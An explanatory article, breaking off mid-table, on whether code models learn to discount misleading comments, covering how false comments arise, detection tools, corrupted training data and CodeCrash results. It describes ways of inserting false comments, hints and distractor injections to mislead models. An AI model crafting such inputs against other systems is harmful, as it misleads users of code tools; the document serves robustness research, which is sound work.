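# Training code models on misleading comments: do they learn to discount them?

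## What comments do in code, and what it means for a model to discount one

A code model is a language model that reads and writes computer programs. Developers train it on large collections of existing code, which include comments. Comments are notes in ordinary language that programmers leave for one another, and they have no effect when the program runs. Most are true and help readers understand what the code does or why it is there, but some are false, often because somebody changed the code without updating the comment.

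A misleading comment is a comment or other documentation that describes the code beside it incorrectly, whether by accident or on purpose. Such comments appear in code models' training data and in the projects the models work on. Researchers also add them deliberately to test or train models. It is an open question whether a model can learn to discount misleading comments, which means giving a comment less weight than the code when the two disagree.

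Take this short Python function, which searches a list from the end:

```python
def find_item(items, target):
    """Return the position of the last item equal to target, or -1 if there is none."""
    for i in range(len(items) - 1, -1, -1):
        if items[i] == target:
            return i
    return -1
```

The text in triple quotes is a docstring, which Python's official convention defines as a string that stands as the first statement of a function, class, method or module. Positions in Python start at zero, so `find_item([4, 7, 4], 4)` returns 2, the position of the second 4. It returns 2 whatever the docstring contains. Here are three docstrings for the same code:

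| Docstring | Relation to the code | Answer it suggests for `find_item([4, 7, 4], 4)` |
|---|---|---|
| Return the position of the last item equal to target, or -1 if there is none. | True | 2 |
| Part of the inventory module. Keep lines under 80 characters. | Irrelevant | None |
| Return the position of the first item equal to target, or -1 if there is none. | False | 0 |

### Why a comment helps a model predict code

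Training usually has two steps. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across a huge body of text and code. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on examples of one task, each pairing an input with the desired output. For bug repair, the input is a faulty method and the output is the repaired one (Vitale, Scalabrino and colleagues, *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing*, 2026).

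Docstrings matter because code models are trained to predict the next token. Given the tokens t₁ to tₙ, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, p(tₙ₊₁ | t₁, …, tₙ), and training adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. A docstring comes before the body of its function, so it is part of the context for every token in the body. When the model reaches `range(` in `find_item`, the function's name alone makes a forward loop more likely, since most search functions start at the front. The word "last" in the docstring raises the probability of `len(items) - 1, -1, -1`. Across millions of functions with mostly true docstrings, a model predicts better if it uses them, so training reinforces their use without separately checking whether a given docstring is true.

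In *Inside Out*, Imani, Moshirpour and Ahmed (2025) found that a simple linear classifier trained on the internal activations of three related models could separate code with comments from code without. They then pushed the activations towards or away from the "comment" side. Performance on code completion, translation and refinement changed by between -90% and +67%, depending on the model and the task. The manipulation concerned the presence of comments, so it doesn't show whether the models compare a comment's content with the code.

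In *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence*, Eghbali, Liu and Pradel (2026) tested how much a docstring conveys without the function's body. They gave a model a function's signature, its docstring and a test with the expected value missing, and kept only tests that the model could complete when it saw the body. With the developers' own docstrings, the model filled in 58.3% of 480 values correctly. The figure rose to 74.2% with fuller docstrings, which a tool had revised until a model could rebuild the function from them. The model also saw the function's name, so the docstrings don't account for all of its success. Still, the gap between the two figures shows that a docstring can be consistent with the code and leave out much of what a reader needs, as in one of their examples, where the whole docstring is "Soft breaks".

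The usual measure of code writing is pass@1, the share of problems a model gets right with a single answer, normally judged by running tests. *Talking to Itself While Coding* (2026) studied the comments models write alongside their own code. Supplying correct comments from outside raised pass@1 by 17.2% on average. Suppressing comments lowered it by up to 14.5% for some models and raised it for others.

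Other studies also find that the effect of comments is uneven. In *Revisiting the Role of Natural Language Code Comments in Code Translation* (2026), adding model-written comments to programs changed translation performance by between -90% and +435%. *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025), which had seven models write whole classes, found no significant effect of docstrings on the pass rate or on the kinds of error. A comment helps when it adds information the model could not get from the names and the surrounding code, but many comments add no such information.

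### How comments become false

Comments most often become misleading because someone changes the code without updating them. The Linux kernel takes in about 13,000 sets of changes every two to three months. In *We Must Have Missed This Comment*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2026) searched the comments in one version of the kernel and found 869 references to functions that no longer exist. One comment, from January 2010, was about a function that developers removed three months later. It was still there in version 6.18, next to a line of code that could no longer run. Kernel maintainers have accepted 50 of the 75 patches the team submitted.

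`find_item` could have gotten its false docstring in the same way. Perhaps it once searched from the front, and a programmer reversed the loop to get the most recent entry but didn't update the docstring.

Other false comments were never true. *CASCADE* (Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues, 2026) describes a function in Apache's widely used commons-lang library that was documented as ignoring case when matching text, although it is case-sensitive. The error probably came from a copy-and-paste from a neighbouring function, and the developers fixed it by changing one word. The comparison happens several function calls further down, so someone who read only the function and its documentation could not have caught the error.

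Models also write inaccurate comments. *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution* (Kang, Milliken and Yoo, 2024) checked 540 model-written comments on Java methods by hand. About a fifth of GPT-4's comments contained a false statement, and the two weaker models did worse. One comment described an exception that the method would raise on a bad input, but the code plainly returned a "not a number" value. *ETF* (Maharaj, Munigala and colleagues, 2024) found false descriptions in 130 of 411 code summaries from seven models. Those models are old, so these rates are not a reliable guide to current ones. The kinds of error may persist longer than the rates. In *ReFEree* (Bae, Na and colleagues, 2026), people annotated 300 summaries. Of the inconsistencies they found, 35% concerned what the code does and 33% were irrelevant or ungrounded content. Wrong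 types and wrong names made up most of the rest.

A more recent figure covers the written descriptions of pull requests, which are proposed code changes, rather than comments in the code. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) studied 23,247 pull requests from five AI coding agents and found that the description badly mismatched the change in 1.7% of them. However, its automatic score missed nearly half of the mismatched cases in a hand-labelled sample.

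*DocPrism* (Xu, Wahab and colleagues, 2026) gives the best recent measurement of how often documentation in the code itself is inconsistent with the code. The researchers sampled about 100 documented functions from each of 20 popular open-source projects in Python, TypeScript, C++ and Java, 1,991 in all. A tool built on a language model flagged 17% of them, and the researchers checked every flagged function by hand. They confirmed at least one inconsistency in 211 functions, or 11% of the sample. This is a lower bound, because they did not check the functions the tool left unflagged. On a separate set of 52 functions fully labelled by two researchers, the tool caught 71% of the inconsistent ones.

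The count depends on what qualifies as an inconsistency. Xu and colleagues included direct mismatches, where documentation and code conflict, as with "first" in the docstring of `find_item`. They also included over-promises, where the documentation describes behaviour the code lacks, such as a docstring stating that `find_item` also deletes the item. They left out under-promises, such as a docstring with no mention of the -1, because documentation is normally shorter than the code. They did not decide whether the documentation or the code was wrong. In one TypeScript function, the documentation gives the result as the highest index plus one, but the code returns the highest index. A reader who doesn't know the project cannot tell which result its developers intended.

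Eleven per cent is a substantial rate in popular, maintained projects, but a model that treats documentation as accurate will still usually be right, so ordinary training data encourages it to keep doing so.

### How tools detect false comments

Early detectors used rules to check a few fixed kinds of comment, such as those about which lock a function needs, against the code. Later ones learned from labelled examples. A popular dataset takes two successive versions of a function and pairs the old comment with the new code, assuming that the comment was changed because it had become false. Xu and colleagues tested a detector fine-tuned on that dataset. By their own hand check, 83% of its warnings on the dataset were right. On existing documentation in real Java projects, it flagged every function, and only 8% of its warnings were right. Manufactured false comments can differ a good deal from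 natural ones, so a model that has learned to resist only the manufactured kind may not resist the natural kind.

Simply asking a language model whether code and documentation agree works poorly too. Under standard prompts, models flagged over 90% of functions as inconsistent in most of Xu and colleagues' tests, largely because they reported every undocumented detail. DocPrism has the model fill in a form with separate questions for each kind of inconsistency, then discards the under-promises, where the documentation omits something the code does.

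Kiecker and colleagues run the code instead. Their tool has a language model write tests from the documentation alone. From the false docstring of `find_item`, it might produce a test that expects 0 for the list `[4, 7, 4]`, which the real function fails. Because the test itself could be wrong, the tool also has the model write a new version of the function from the same docstring. The tool reports an inconsistency if the new version passes a test that the original fails, and no test passes on the original but fails on the new version. In real projects, it found 13 previously unreported inconsistencies, 10 of which developers have since fixed.

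Detectors like these could clean some false comments out of a model's training data, but that would not teach the model how to handle false comments in later inputs.

### Three abilities that are easy to confuse

Ignoring a false comment in the prompt is the simplest form of discounting to test. A tester can show the model all of `find_item`, including the false docstring, and ask what `find_item([4, 7, 4], 4)` returns. According to the code, the right answer is 2. Maharaj and colleagues report a real failure in which Llama 3 70B described a Java method's input as "name=value" pairs. That description matched a commented-out pattern in the method, but the live code used a different one.

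A model can also discount a misleading comment during training by not learning the false statement in it, and this can be tested without a misleading comment in the prompt. Suppose the training data contains many functions that search backward and return the last match, but their docstrings describe them as returning the first. A user later asks the model for a function that finds the first match, and it writes a backward loop. Since the prompt was accurate, the error came from what the model learned in training. A model might avoid learning such errors and still follow a false docstring in its prompt, or the reverse.

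Selective discounting means discounting false comments while still gaining from true ones. Testing for it requires a case where the comment is useful. For example, a tester can give the model only the signature of `find_item` and its true docstring, without the body, and ask the same question. The docstring is then the only sign that the search runs backwards. A model that disregards it will probably answer 0, since search functions usually return the first match. A coding agent is in much the same position when it reads a library's documentation without opening its source.

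| What the model does | Full code, false docstring | Signature and true docstring, no body |
|---|---|---|
| Follows every comment | 0 (wrong) | 2 (right) |
| Ignores every comment | 2 (right) | Probably 0 (wrong) |
| Discounts selectively | 2 (right) | 2 (right) |

A study that used only the middle column could not tell the last two rows apart. A model that had learned to skip all comments would get a perfect score, and skipping them is easy to learn if every comment in the training examples is false. Even an ideal reader goes wrong when given a false docstring and no function body, because discounting a comment requires something to check it against.

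Whether a model should discount a comment also depends on the question it is asked. Vitale and colleagues give the example of a one-line function, `return sorted(list)`, which puts capital letters before lowercase ones. If its author wanted an order that ignores case, the line is a bug, and only a comment can reveal it. Following the code over the comment is right when the question is what a program does, but it can be wrong, as in this example, when the question is what the program should do.

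No published study appears to have fine-tuned a code model on false comments and then checked both that it resists new false ones and that it still uses true ones. Vitale and colleagues tested whether training with comments helps a model use them. They fine-tuned two models to repair Java bugs, with and without comments in the training examples, and counted repairs identical to the developers' own. Adding comments at test time raised CodeT5+'s score from 3.26% to 3.73% if it had trained without comments, and from 2.78% to 9.80% if it had trained with them. DeepSeek-Coder's score rose from 5.57% to 7.90% and from 5.09% to 12.77%, respectively. So fine-tuning can change how much a model benefits from comments. But GPT-3.5 had written these comments from the repaired code, which makes them unusually helpful, and the researchers included no deliberately false ones.

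## How degraded training examples are built and what they reward

To train a model to discount misleading comments, researchers usually start by building degraded examples. In each one, they deliberately make one part, such as a comment, wrong, irrelevant or noisy. The same false docstring can be used to train a model either to discount comments or to trust them, depending on what the model must produce in response.

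### Wrong inputs and wrong targets

Researchers call the desired output in a fine-tuning example its target. The loss measures how far the model is from producing it. Usually it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the target:

loss = −log p(target | input)

If the model gives the target a probability of 0.3, the loss is 1.20. At 0.9, the loss is 0.11. Training adjusts the model to lower the loss, so it reinforces any behavior that does so, whether or not the researchers intended it.

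Input corruption puts the wrong text in what the model reads and keeps the target correct. For `find_item`, the input could be this:

```python
def find_item(items, target):
    """Return the position of the first item equal to target, or -1 if there is none."""
    for i in range(len(items) - 1, -1, -1):
        if items[i] == target:
            return i
    return -1

# What does find_item([4, 7, 4], 4) return?
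```

The target is 2 but the docstring suggests 0, so the loss is high for a model that relies on the docstring and low for one that traces the loop. Target corruption instead trains the model to produce the wrong text as part of its output. The table compares both kinds of corruption with a clean example.

| Example | Input | Target | What lowers the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Code, true docstring, question | 2 | Following the code or the docstring |
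| Input corruption | Code, false docstring, question | 2 | Following the code |
| Target corruption, wrong answer | Code, false docstring, question | 0 | Following the docstring |
| Target corruption, wrong description | Code without a docstring, request to write one | "Return the position of the first item…" | Describing a backward search as a forward one |

The clean example shows why a model learns little about discounting comments from ordinary data. The code and the docstring both lead to 2, so a model that ignores the loop does as well as one that traces it.

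In *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) corrupted training inputs with distractors, which are pieces of irrelevant or misleading text. Each distractor was an unrelated task, such as a competition maths problem, with an instruction to solve it. The target was a correct response to the original task, so the loss rewarded answering as if the distractor were absent.

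The same arrangement works in reinforcement learning, where a reward for good outputs takes the place of the loss. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write programs over several attempts, with a failed test as feedback after each attempt. It made some of the feedback wrong by swapping the expected outputs of two tests whose outputs differed. For `find_item`, a swap might produce a test that expects -1 for a list that does contain the target. The swapped values look plausible because each is a real output of the same function. The reward still came from correct tests hidden from the model, so fitting the false ones earned no reward.

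When the task is to write code, corrupting the input makes the right target less clear. If the input is only the signature of `find_item` with the false docstring, and the target is the real body, the target matches the original function but doesn't do what the docstring describes. The loss then rewards the fault described earlier, writing a backward loop when asked for the first match.

Pre-training mixes corrupted inputs and corrupted targets. The model learns to predict every token in a file, so a false docstring is first a target, then an input when the model predicts the function body. In fine-tuning, researchers can separate the two by computing the loss only on the output.

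### False, irrelevant and garbled text

Wrong text can be false, irrelevant or garbled, and a good reader treats each kind differently. False text describes the code incorrectly, so a model has to compare it with the code to detect the error. A model can often dismiss irrelevant text by its topic, without checking the code. Garbled text ("Retrun the positoin of the lsat item") still carries true information, so a model should work out what it means and use it.

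The last case involves noisy instructions rather than misleading comments. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, fine-tuned code models on instructions with typing errors, synonyms, changed tenses and round-trip translations. This training rewards a model for relying on the words despite the noise, which is nearly the opposite of discounting them. However, a perturbation can also make an instruction misleading. In one test prompt, the original task is to check whether a list contains any two numbers closer together than a threshold. In the perturbed version, the task is to check that "any two numbers are closer together" than the threshold, which a careful reader could take to mean every pair.

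The clearest method for writing false comments comes from a test, not a training set. *CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) inserted two kinds of false comments into short programs and asked models to predict what the programs return. For the generic kind, GPT-4o drafted statements that would contradict almost any function. The researchers kept 20 for each kind of code element, such as a loop or a return statement, and 5 for each common data operation, and a script inserted them. One example is "The '{variable}' variable is initialized but never populated", with the variable's real name filled in. For the specific kind, GPT-4o saw a program with its correct output and wrote comments that gave a wrong one. For example, a function that returns 2 got the comment "The return value is 3". *TREAT* (2025), a broader evaluation of code models, later adopted both kinds.

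The two sorts would reward different things as training data. The generic comments share a stock vocabulary of redundant steps, placeholders and variables that serve no purpose, so a model could learn to recognise that style and skip it without reading the code. A false return value is harder to detect, because the model has to work through the program to see that 3 is wrong. But every such hint has the same form, so a model that learned never to believe a comment about a return value would do just as well as one that worked through the program.

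### Random and systematic errors

An error is random if it differs unpredictably from case to case, and systematic if it follows one rule that a model can learn. If researchers falsify docstrings by always swapping "first" and "last", a model can answer every question by swapping the words back, without reading the code. If they instead change a different detail in each function's docstring, no single rule corrects the errors, and the code is the only dependable source.

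When training targets are corrupted, whether the errors are random or follow one rule can affect whether the model learns them at all. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on maths problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov then compared the probability of the correct solution with that of all the wrong ones the error generator could have produced. A model that copied the training frequencies would give the correct solution a 50% share. With random errors, a model of 86 million parameters gave it 59.0%. With one consistent false rule, the share was 48.8%, so the model did not favour the correct solution. With a different single-rule corruption, the share was 55.6%, so consistency alone does not determine the outcome. These were tiny models of arithmetic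 and algebra, but the results are a reason to be wary of any experiment that produces all its false comments by one rule.

Researchers must also choose how many examples to corrupt. Liu and colleagues tried seven proportions from 0% to 100% and found that corrupting 50% to 70% best balanced robustness with ordinary accuracy. Chen and colleagues used false feedback in about a third of the training examples for each of two models (6,417 alongside 13,422 clean examples for one, and 6,894 alongside 13,112 for the other). Neither figure applies to comments, since Liu and colleagues studied garbled instructions and Chen and colleagues studied swapped test results.

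Whoever builds the examples can also mark the corrupted ones, for instance with a tag that the model sees. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) studies what models learn from marks of this kind. Real projects do not tag their false comments, however. A model trained on unmarked examples has to learn for itself which signs indicate a false comment, and a conflict with the code is the sign most likely to appear in real projects too.

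### When trusting a comment pays

A small calculation with invented inputs gives a rough idea of how many comments must be false before a model does better to follow the code. It is an illustration, not a finding about any model.

Suppose a question about a function has only two possible answers. A comment is true, and so points to the right answer, with probability r. The model reads the code correctly with probability a, and the two kinds of error are independent. Comment and reading then conflict in just two situations. Either the comment is true and the model has misread the code, which has probability r(1 − a), or the comment is false and the model has read the code correctly, which has probability a(1 − r). So in a conflict, the odds that the comment is right are

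r(1 − a) / (a(1 − r))

If comments are correct 95% of the time (r = 0.95) and the model's own reading of the code is correct 80% of the time (a = 0.80), the odds favor the comment by 0.19 / 0.04, or 4.75 to 1, when the two disagree. The model should therefore side with the comment.

| True comments (r) | Correct readings (a) | Odds that the comment is right | Better bet in a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
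| 0.95 | 0.80 | 4.75 to 1 | Comment |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 to 1 | Neither |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.25 to 1 | Code |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.39 to 1 | Code |

Training rewards following the code over the comments when r, the share of comments that are true, falls below a, the model's accuracy at reading the code. If a is 0.80 and 95% of the comments start out true, researchers would have to falsify about 16% of the comments to reach that point, since 0.95 × 0.84 is roughly 0.80. If a is 0.98, following the code is already more accurate without any falsified comments.

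Once r drops below 1 − a, here 0.20, comments are wrong so often that the best policy is to answer against them, even when the model's own reading agrees with the comment. This happens when about 79% of comments are falsified. An experiment that falsifies every comment may therefore train a model to contradict comments, which is no more useful than believing them all.

Discounting comments can also make the model less accurate when it meets ordinary comments again, since 95% of those are still true. If the model still reads code correctly only 80% of the time, trusting its own reading over the comments lowers its accuracy from 95% to 80%. Discounting helps only if the model reads code well or can tell when it has read it correctly.

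Real values of a vary widely. Lam and colleagues had 17 models, all from 2024 or early 2025, directly predict the outputs of programs without comments, and the models got between 35% and 74% right. Three models that reason at length before answering scored between 93% and 100%. Xu and colleagues found inconsistencies in 11% of documented functions, which suggests that r is near 0.9, although a docstring with one false detail can still be accurate for other questions about the function.

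The assumptions fail in several ways. A program's output can usually take far more than two values, so the comment and the model's reading of the code can both be wrong and still disagree. The errors are not independent either, because a long, convoluted function is easy to misread and easy to document badly. Worse, the comment can influence the reading, because the model processes the code and the comment together. At its high reasoning setting, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 98% and 100% on Lam and colleagues' two sets of programs without comments. Its scores fell by 13 and 28 points when the researchers added false hints about the output, although by the calculation it should have followed the code.

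Both r and a also differ from case to case. A model may be almost certain about a one-line function and unsure about a long one, so a good reader would weigh each conflict separately. The loss also rewards well-judged probabilities more than full commitment to one answer. At odds of 4.75 to 1 in favor of the comment's answer, the average loss is lowest when the model gives that answer a probability of 83%.

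Training on degraded examples can change how well a model reads code as well as how much it trusts comments. Answering thousands of questions about what programs return is practice in reading code, even if every comment is true. A model that resists false comments after this training may therefore have only become better at reading code, without trusting comments any less.

### Measuring the damage

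Relative degradation is the fall in score caused by a perturbation, divided by the unperturbed score:

relative degradation = (unperturbed score − perturbed score) / unperturbed score

Liu and colleagues calculate relative degradation from pass@1 scores. Before fine-tuning, CodeLlama-7B solved 28.7% of one set of programming problems, and 3.2% when they garbled the instructions. The relative degradation is (28.7 − 3.2) / 28.7, or 89%, and the absolute drop is 25.5 percentage points. Studies report both kinds of figure, which are easy to confuse. The average degradation of 23.2% in the published version of *CodeCrash*, for example, is relative.

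Dividing the drop in score by the unperturbed score makes strong and weak models comparable, but the ratio can improve even when a model gets worse on both normal and garbled instructions. Liu and colleagues' smallest model, StarCoderBase-1B, scored 21.3% on normal instructions and 17.9% on garbled ones after fine-tuning on clean data, a relative degradation of 16%. After fine-tuning on garbled data, it scored 20.2% and 17.7%, a relative degradation of 12%. The ratio fell only because the normal score dropped more than the garbled score. The ratio can also go negative, as it did for a model that scored 13.8% on normal instructions and 14.3% on garbled ones.

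The measured effect of false comments depends on the choice of baseline. If a model scores 95% with true comments, 80% with none and 60% with false ones, its relative degradation is 37% measured from true comments and 25% measured from none. Lam and colleagues removed all comments before measuring their baseline, so their figures show the harm from false comments but exclude any benefit true ones would have added.

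### The controls a sound experiment needs

If a model makes fewer mistakes with false comments after training on them, it may have learned to discount comments selectively. It may instead have learned something simpler, and each simpler explanation has to be tested with its own comparison.

| Control | The simpler explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| A model fine-tuned on clean data | Any practice at the task would have helped as much |
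| New kinds of false comment | The model has learned to spot the training set's own errors |
| True comments | The model ignores or contradicts all comments |
| No comments | The model has become better or worse at reading code |

Fine-tuning on clean data can produce most of the gain that appears to come from degraded data. Across Liu and colleagues' models, garbled instructions caused a mean relative degradation of 78.2% before any fine-tuning, 12.8% after fine-tuning on clean data, and 8.2% after fine-tuning on garbled data. Zhang and colleagues compared their trained models only with the original ones. They trained on only the best responses from other reasoning models, so some of the improvement may come from the quality of those responses rather than from the distractors. Chen and colleagues did train models with and without the false feedback, but they added the perturbed examples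 to the clean set instead of replacing part of it, so the models trained with false feedback had about 50% more examples. A cleaner comparison would hold the number of examples and training steps fixed.

Resistance to one kind of degraded text often fails to transfer to another. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned StarCoderBase-1B on reworded sentences, its relative degradation was 3.4% on reworded instructions but 26.6% on misspelled ones, not far below the 32.9% of the model fine-tuned on clean data. Zhang and colleagues chose the type and position of each distractor at random to keep their models from adapting to one pattern. Variety in training helps, but only testing on a type of error absent from the training set can show whether the resistance is general. For comments, the most informative new type would be false comments that arose naturally in real projects.

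True comments are the control that researchers most easily leave out, since the aim is to teach models to resist false ones. Chen and colleagues found that training on false feedback made their models more cautious about feedback in general, and one model did slightly worse on a separate benchmark. To check for a similar effect with comments, the test has to include questions that can't be answered without the comment, such as the earlier question that omits the function body.

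Scores with no comments give the reference point for the rest. The difference between true comments and none is what the model gains from comments, and the difference between none and false ones is what it loses. These invented scores show how two models can look equally robust:

| Model | No comments | True comments | False comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on clean data | 85% | 96% | 60% |
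| Fine-tuned on false comments, model A | 88% | 89% | 87% |
| Fine-tuned on false comments, model B | 88% | 96% | 87% |

Relative degradation, measured from the scores without comments, is 29% for the model fine-tuned on clean data and 1% for both A and B. Model A now makes almost no use of comments. Model B still gains eight points from true comments, possibly by relying on a comment only where its prediction from the code alone is uncertain. False comments would lower its score little in those cases, because it would probably have answered wrongly anyway.

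## Tests of code reading with false comments

*CodeCrash*, the source of the false comments described in the previous section, tests whether models ignore a false comment in the prompt, the simplest kind of discounting. In each of its 1,279 problems, a model must state what a short program returns for a given input. The test involves no training, so it shows how models behave after ordinary training, without any attempt to teach them to discount comments.

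### How CodeCrash works

Lam and colleagues took their problems from two existing benchmarks, 800 from CRUXEval and 479 from LiveCodeBench. Each CRUXEval problem uses a short Python function written by a language model, with the uninformative name `f`. The LiveCodeBench problems draw on 85 solutions that people submitted to the programming site LeetCode. These solutions have more complex structures and meaningful names.

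Here is the earlier function `find_item` with two false comments in the style of *CodeCrash*:

```python
def find_item(items, target):
    for i in range(len(items) - 1, -1, -1):  # This loop has no effect on the result.
        if items[i] == target:
            return i  # The return value is 0.
    return -1
```

The first comment is false because the loop finds the position that the function returns. The second is false for `find_item([4, 7, 4], 4)`, which returns 2.

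To get a baseline, the researchers removed every original comment and put the code into a standard format. They then added one kind of false text at a time and ran each altered program to check that it still worked.

The researchers placed the generic false comments, like the first one above, beside eight kinds of code element. For variables, they asked GPT-4o for realistic comments that would fit any variable and make it seem useless, then selected by hand the ones that plainly contradicted the code.

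The false print statements carry the same sort of message inside a `print` call, which runs but doesn't affect what the function returns. The researchers included them because a simple script can strip out comments but not print statements, and because they show whether models give comments more weight than other English text in a program.

The researchers checked that each false hint, like the second comment above, was actually false. They placed each one at the function's definition or its return statement.

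### How far scores fell

Seventeen models answered directly, without writing out any working. The table gives the average fall in pass@1, in percentage points.

| False text added | CRUXEval | LiveCodeBench | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic comments | 12.0 | 16.0 | 13.5 |
| Print statements | 12.3 | 15.0 | 13.3 |
| Hints about the output | 7.1 | 17.8 | 11.1 |

False print statements hurt the models' performance almost exactly as much as false comments did. So these models were using whatever English they found in the program, without giving special authority to comments.

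Hints did far more harm on LiveCodeBench than on CRUXEval. Lam and colleagues argue that this is because models rely on a hint when the program is too complex for them to work out. That fits the earlier calculation, in which a comment deserves more weight when the model reads the code less reliably. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because the 17 models' average clean scores were close, at 59% on CRUXEval and 54% on LiveCodeBench.

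The models also differed widely from one another, which the averages don't show. On LiveCodeBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 7 points with generic comments and 32 with hints, while Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 34 with generic comments and 13 with hints. A model's resistance to one kind of false comment therefore does not reliably predict its resistance to another.

Larger models' scores generally fell less. Generic comments reduced the score of Llama 3.1 by 25% for the version with 8 billion parameters, 22% for the one with 70 billion and 9% for the one with 405 billion. Scores also fell as the researchers inserted comments more densely, and they fell faster for smaller models.

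Extra training on code had a mixed effect. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained on much more code, had a higher clean score (63% against 60%) and was hurt less by hints. But generic false comments lowered its score by 28%, against 24% for the ordinary version. This is only one pair of models, but the result fits the earlier point that ordinary code gives a model little reason to discount comments.

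### Why the published figure is 23.2%

The drops above are in percentage points and come from the first version of the paper. In the version published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, Lam and colleagues report an average drop of 23.2%. This figure is relative to the score on clean code, so it does not mean that the results got worse. For example, DeepSeek-V3 scored 67.8% on clean code and lost 17.5 points when generic comments were added, which is 26% of its score.

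The 23.2% average also includes changes other than false text. Half its weight comes from changes to the code itself, in which the researchers renamed variables, rewrote conditions in roundabout ways and inserted code that never runs. Hints make up a quarter of the weight, and generic comments and print statements make up an eighth each. The average relative drop is 24.1% for generic comments, 23.6% for print statements and 19.7% for hints. These figures are better to quote for false text, although the weighted average is close to them.

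### What step-by-step working changes

The researchers also asked the same models to work through each program in writing before answering, a method known as chain-of-thought prompting. Clean scores rose a great deal, from 69% to 92% for GPT-4o, and false text did less harm:

| False text added | Relative drop, direct answer | Relative drop, step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Generic comments | 24.1% | 14.9% |
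| Print statements | 23.6% | 19.6% |
| Hints about the output | 19.7% | 6.2% |

Working step by step helped most against hints, probably because a model that has traced the program has its own answer to compare with the hint. A generic comment can interfere with the tracing itself. If it describes a loop as having no effect, the model may leave the loop out of its working and so have no correct answer to compare. In their conference slides, Lam and colleagues call these two failures distraction, where the false text causes errors in the working, and rationalization, where the model finds reasons to accept the hint.

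Print statements were still the most harmful in this setting. Models often copied the printed message into their description of the program's behavior, which is reasonable because the statement does run, but then drew false conclusions from it.

Some models gained nothing from working step by step. Generic comments lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's score by 20% when it answered directly and by 22% when it worked step by step. Qwen2.5-72B's reasoning became slightly shorter as the number of false comments increased, from an average of 295 tokens with none to 275 at full density. Lam and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was reaching conclusions before it had analyzed all the code.

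### Telling models to ignore the comments

Models might follow false comments only because nobody has warned them. To test this, the researchers told three models to "ignore the comments and any other non-code elements" on the LiveCodeBench problems. The table gives the scores with generic false comments.

| Model and method | Clean code | False comments | False comments and the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
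| DeepSeek-V3, direct | 67.8% | 39.7% | 41.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3, step by step | 92.1% | 70.2% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o, direct | 64.5% | 45.7% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 94.4% | 87.5% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, direct | 54.9% | 48.0% | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, step by step | 90.4% | 85.4% | 86.0% |

When the models answered directly, the instruction barely helped, and DeepSeek-V3 recovered only 2 of the 28 points it had lost. When it worked step by step, it recovered 12 of the 22 points it had lost. The other two models gained less. The models gave only one step-by-step answer per problem, so differences of a point or two may be chance.

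An instruction to ignore comments leaves the false text in the model's input, where it can still affect every later token. A model that answers directly also writes down no intermediate results to check a comment against. Evidently, a model told to ignore comments can't necessarily do so, and DeepSeek-V3 could do so to a large extent only when it wrote out its working.

Anyone who wants a model to ignore all comments can delete them before the model sees the code. In CodeCrash, this would restore the clean score exactly, because the clean programs have no comments. But deleting all comments would also remove the true ones, and CodeCrash cannot measure that loss.

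### Reasoning models

Reasoning models are trained to work at length before answering, without being asked. Lam and colleagues tested three, one at two settings. The table gives their scores on LiveCodeBench and the average number of tokens they used per problem.

| Model | Clean score | Generic comments | Hints | Tokens, clean | Tokens, hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.8% | 97.1% | 99.2% | 906 | 2,597 |
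| QwQ-32B | 99.0% | 94.4% | 97.9% | 1,518 | 3,713 |
| o3-mini, low setting | 99.0% | 86.6% | 79.3% | 240 | 330 |
| o3-mini, high setting | 100% | 94.4% | 71.6% | 1,084 | 3,767 |

DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B almost always gave the right answer despite a false hint, but they used two to three times as many tokens. They would reach an answer, find that it conflicted with the hint, and go over the program again.

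More reasoning helped o3-mini on problems with generic comments but hurt it on problems with hints. With hints, it used more than ten times as many tokens at its high setting as at its low setting, but scored 8 points lower. Some answers reached the test's limit of 20,000 tokens, but that can't explain all of the 28-point drop in score, because an average of 3,767 tokens means that at most 19% of answers could have reached the limit.

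False print statements had almost no effect on any of the three models. They lowered DeepSeek-R1's score by less than half a point on either benchmark, while generic comments lowered it by about 3 points. So these models gave more weight to comments than to printed messages, unlike the ordinary models, which were affected by any English text.

On 4 of the 479 problems with hints, QwQ-32B's reasoning broke down. In a case that Lam and colleagues describe in their slides, the model worked out the correct answer, −1, and then came to a comment that gave 12. It looked for a way to get 12, failed, and went back over the program. In the breakdowns, the model went from repeated checks to trying one possibility after another, then to making up explanations, and finally to repeating the word "Hmm" more than 12,000 times. The researchers counted words such as "wait" and "perhaps" in one of these answers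 and found that the total grew with the square of the answer's length.

The token counts show that these models seldom dismissed a false hint after a single check. The four breakdowns are extreme cases of this, though too few to affect the score much. A model that had learned to discount comments well would trace the program once, see that the comment was wrong and stop checking. Experiments that train models for this should therefore report token use as well as accuracy.

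### Newer models

The models in CodeCrash date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them. The best published evidence on later models is *TREAT*, an October 2025 paper from the same laboratory. It applied the CodeCrash methods to new problems from the programming sites GeeksforGeeks and HackerRank, and replaced the function names with uninformative ones. The table shows the relative drops for a selection of its 16 models.

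| Model | Clean score | Generic comments | Print statements | Hints |
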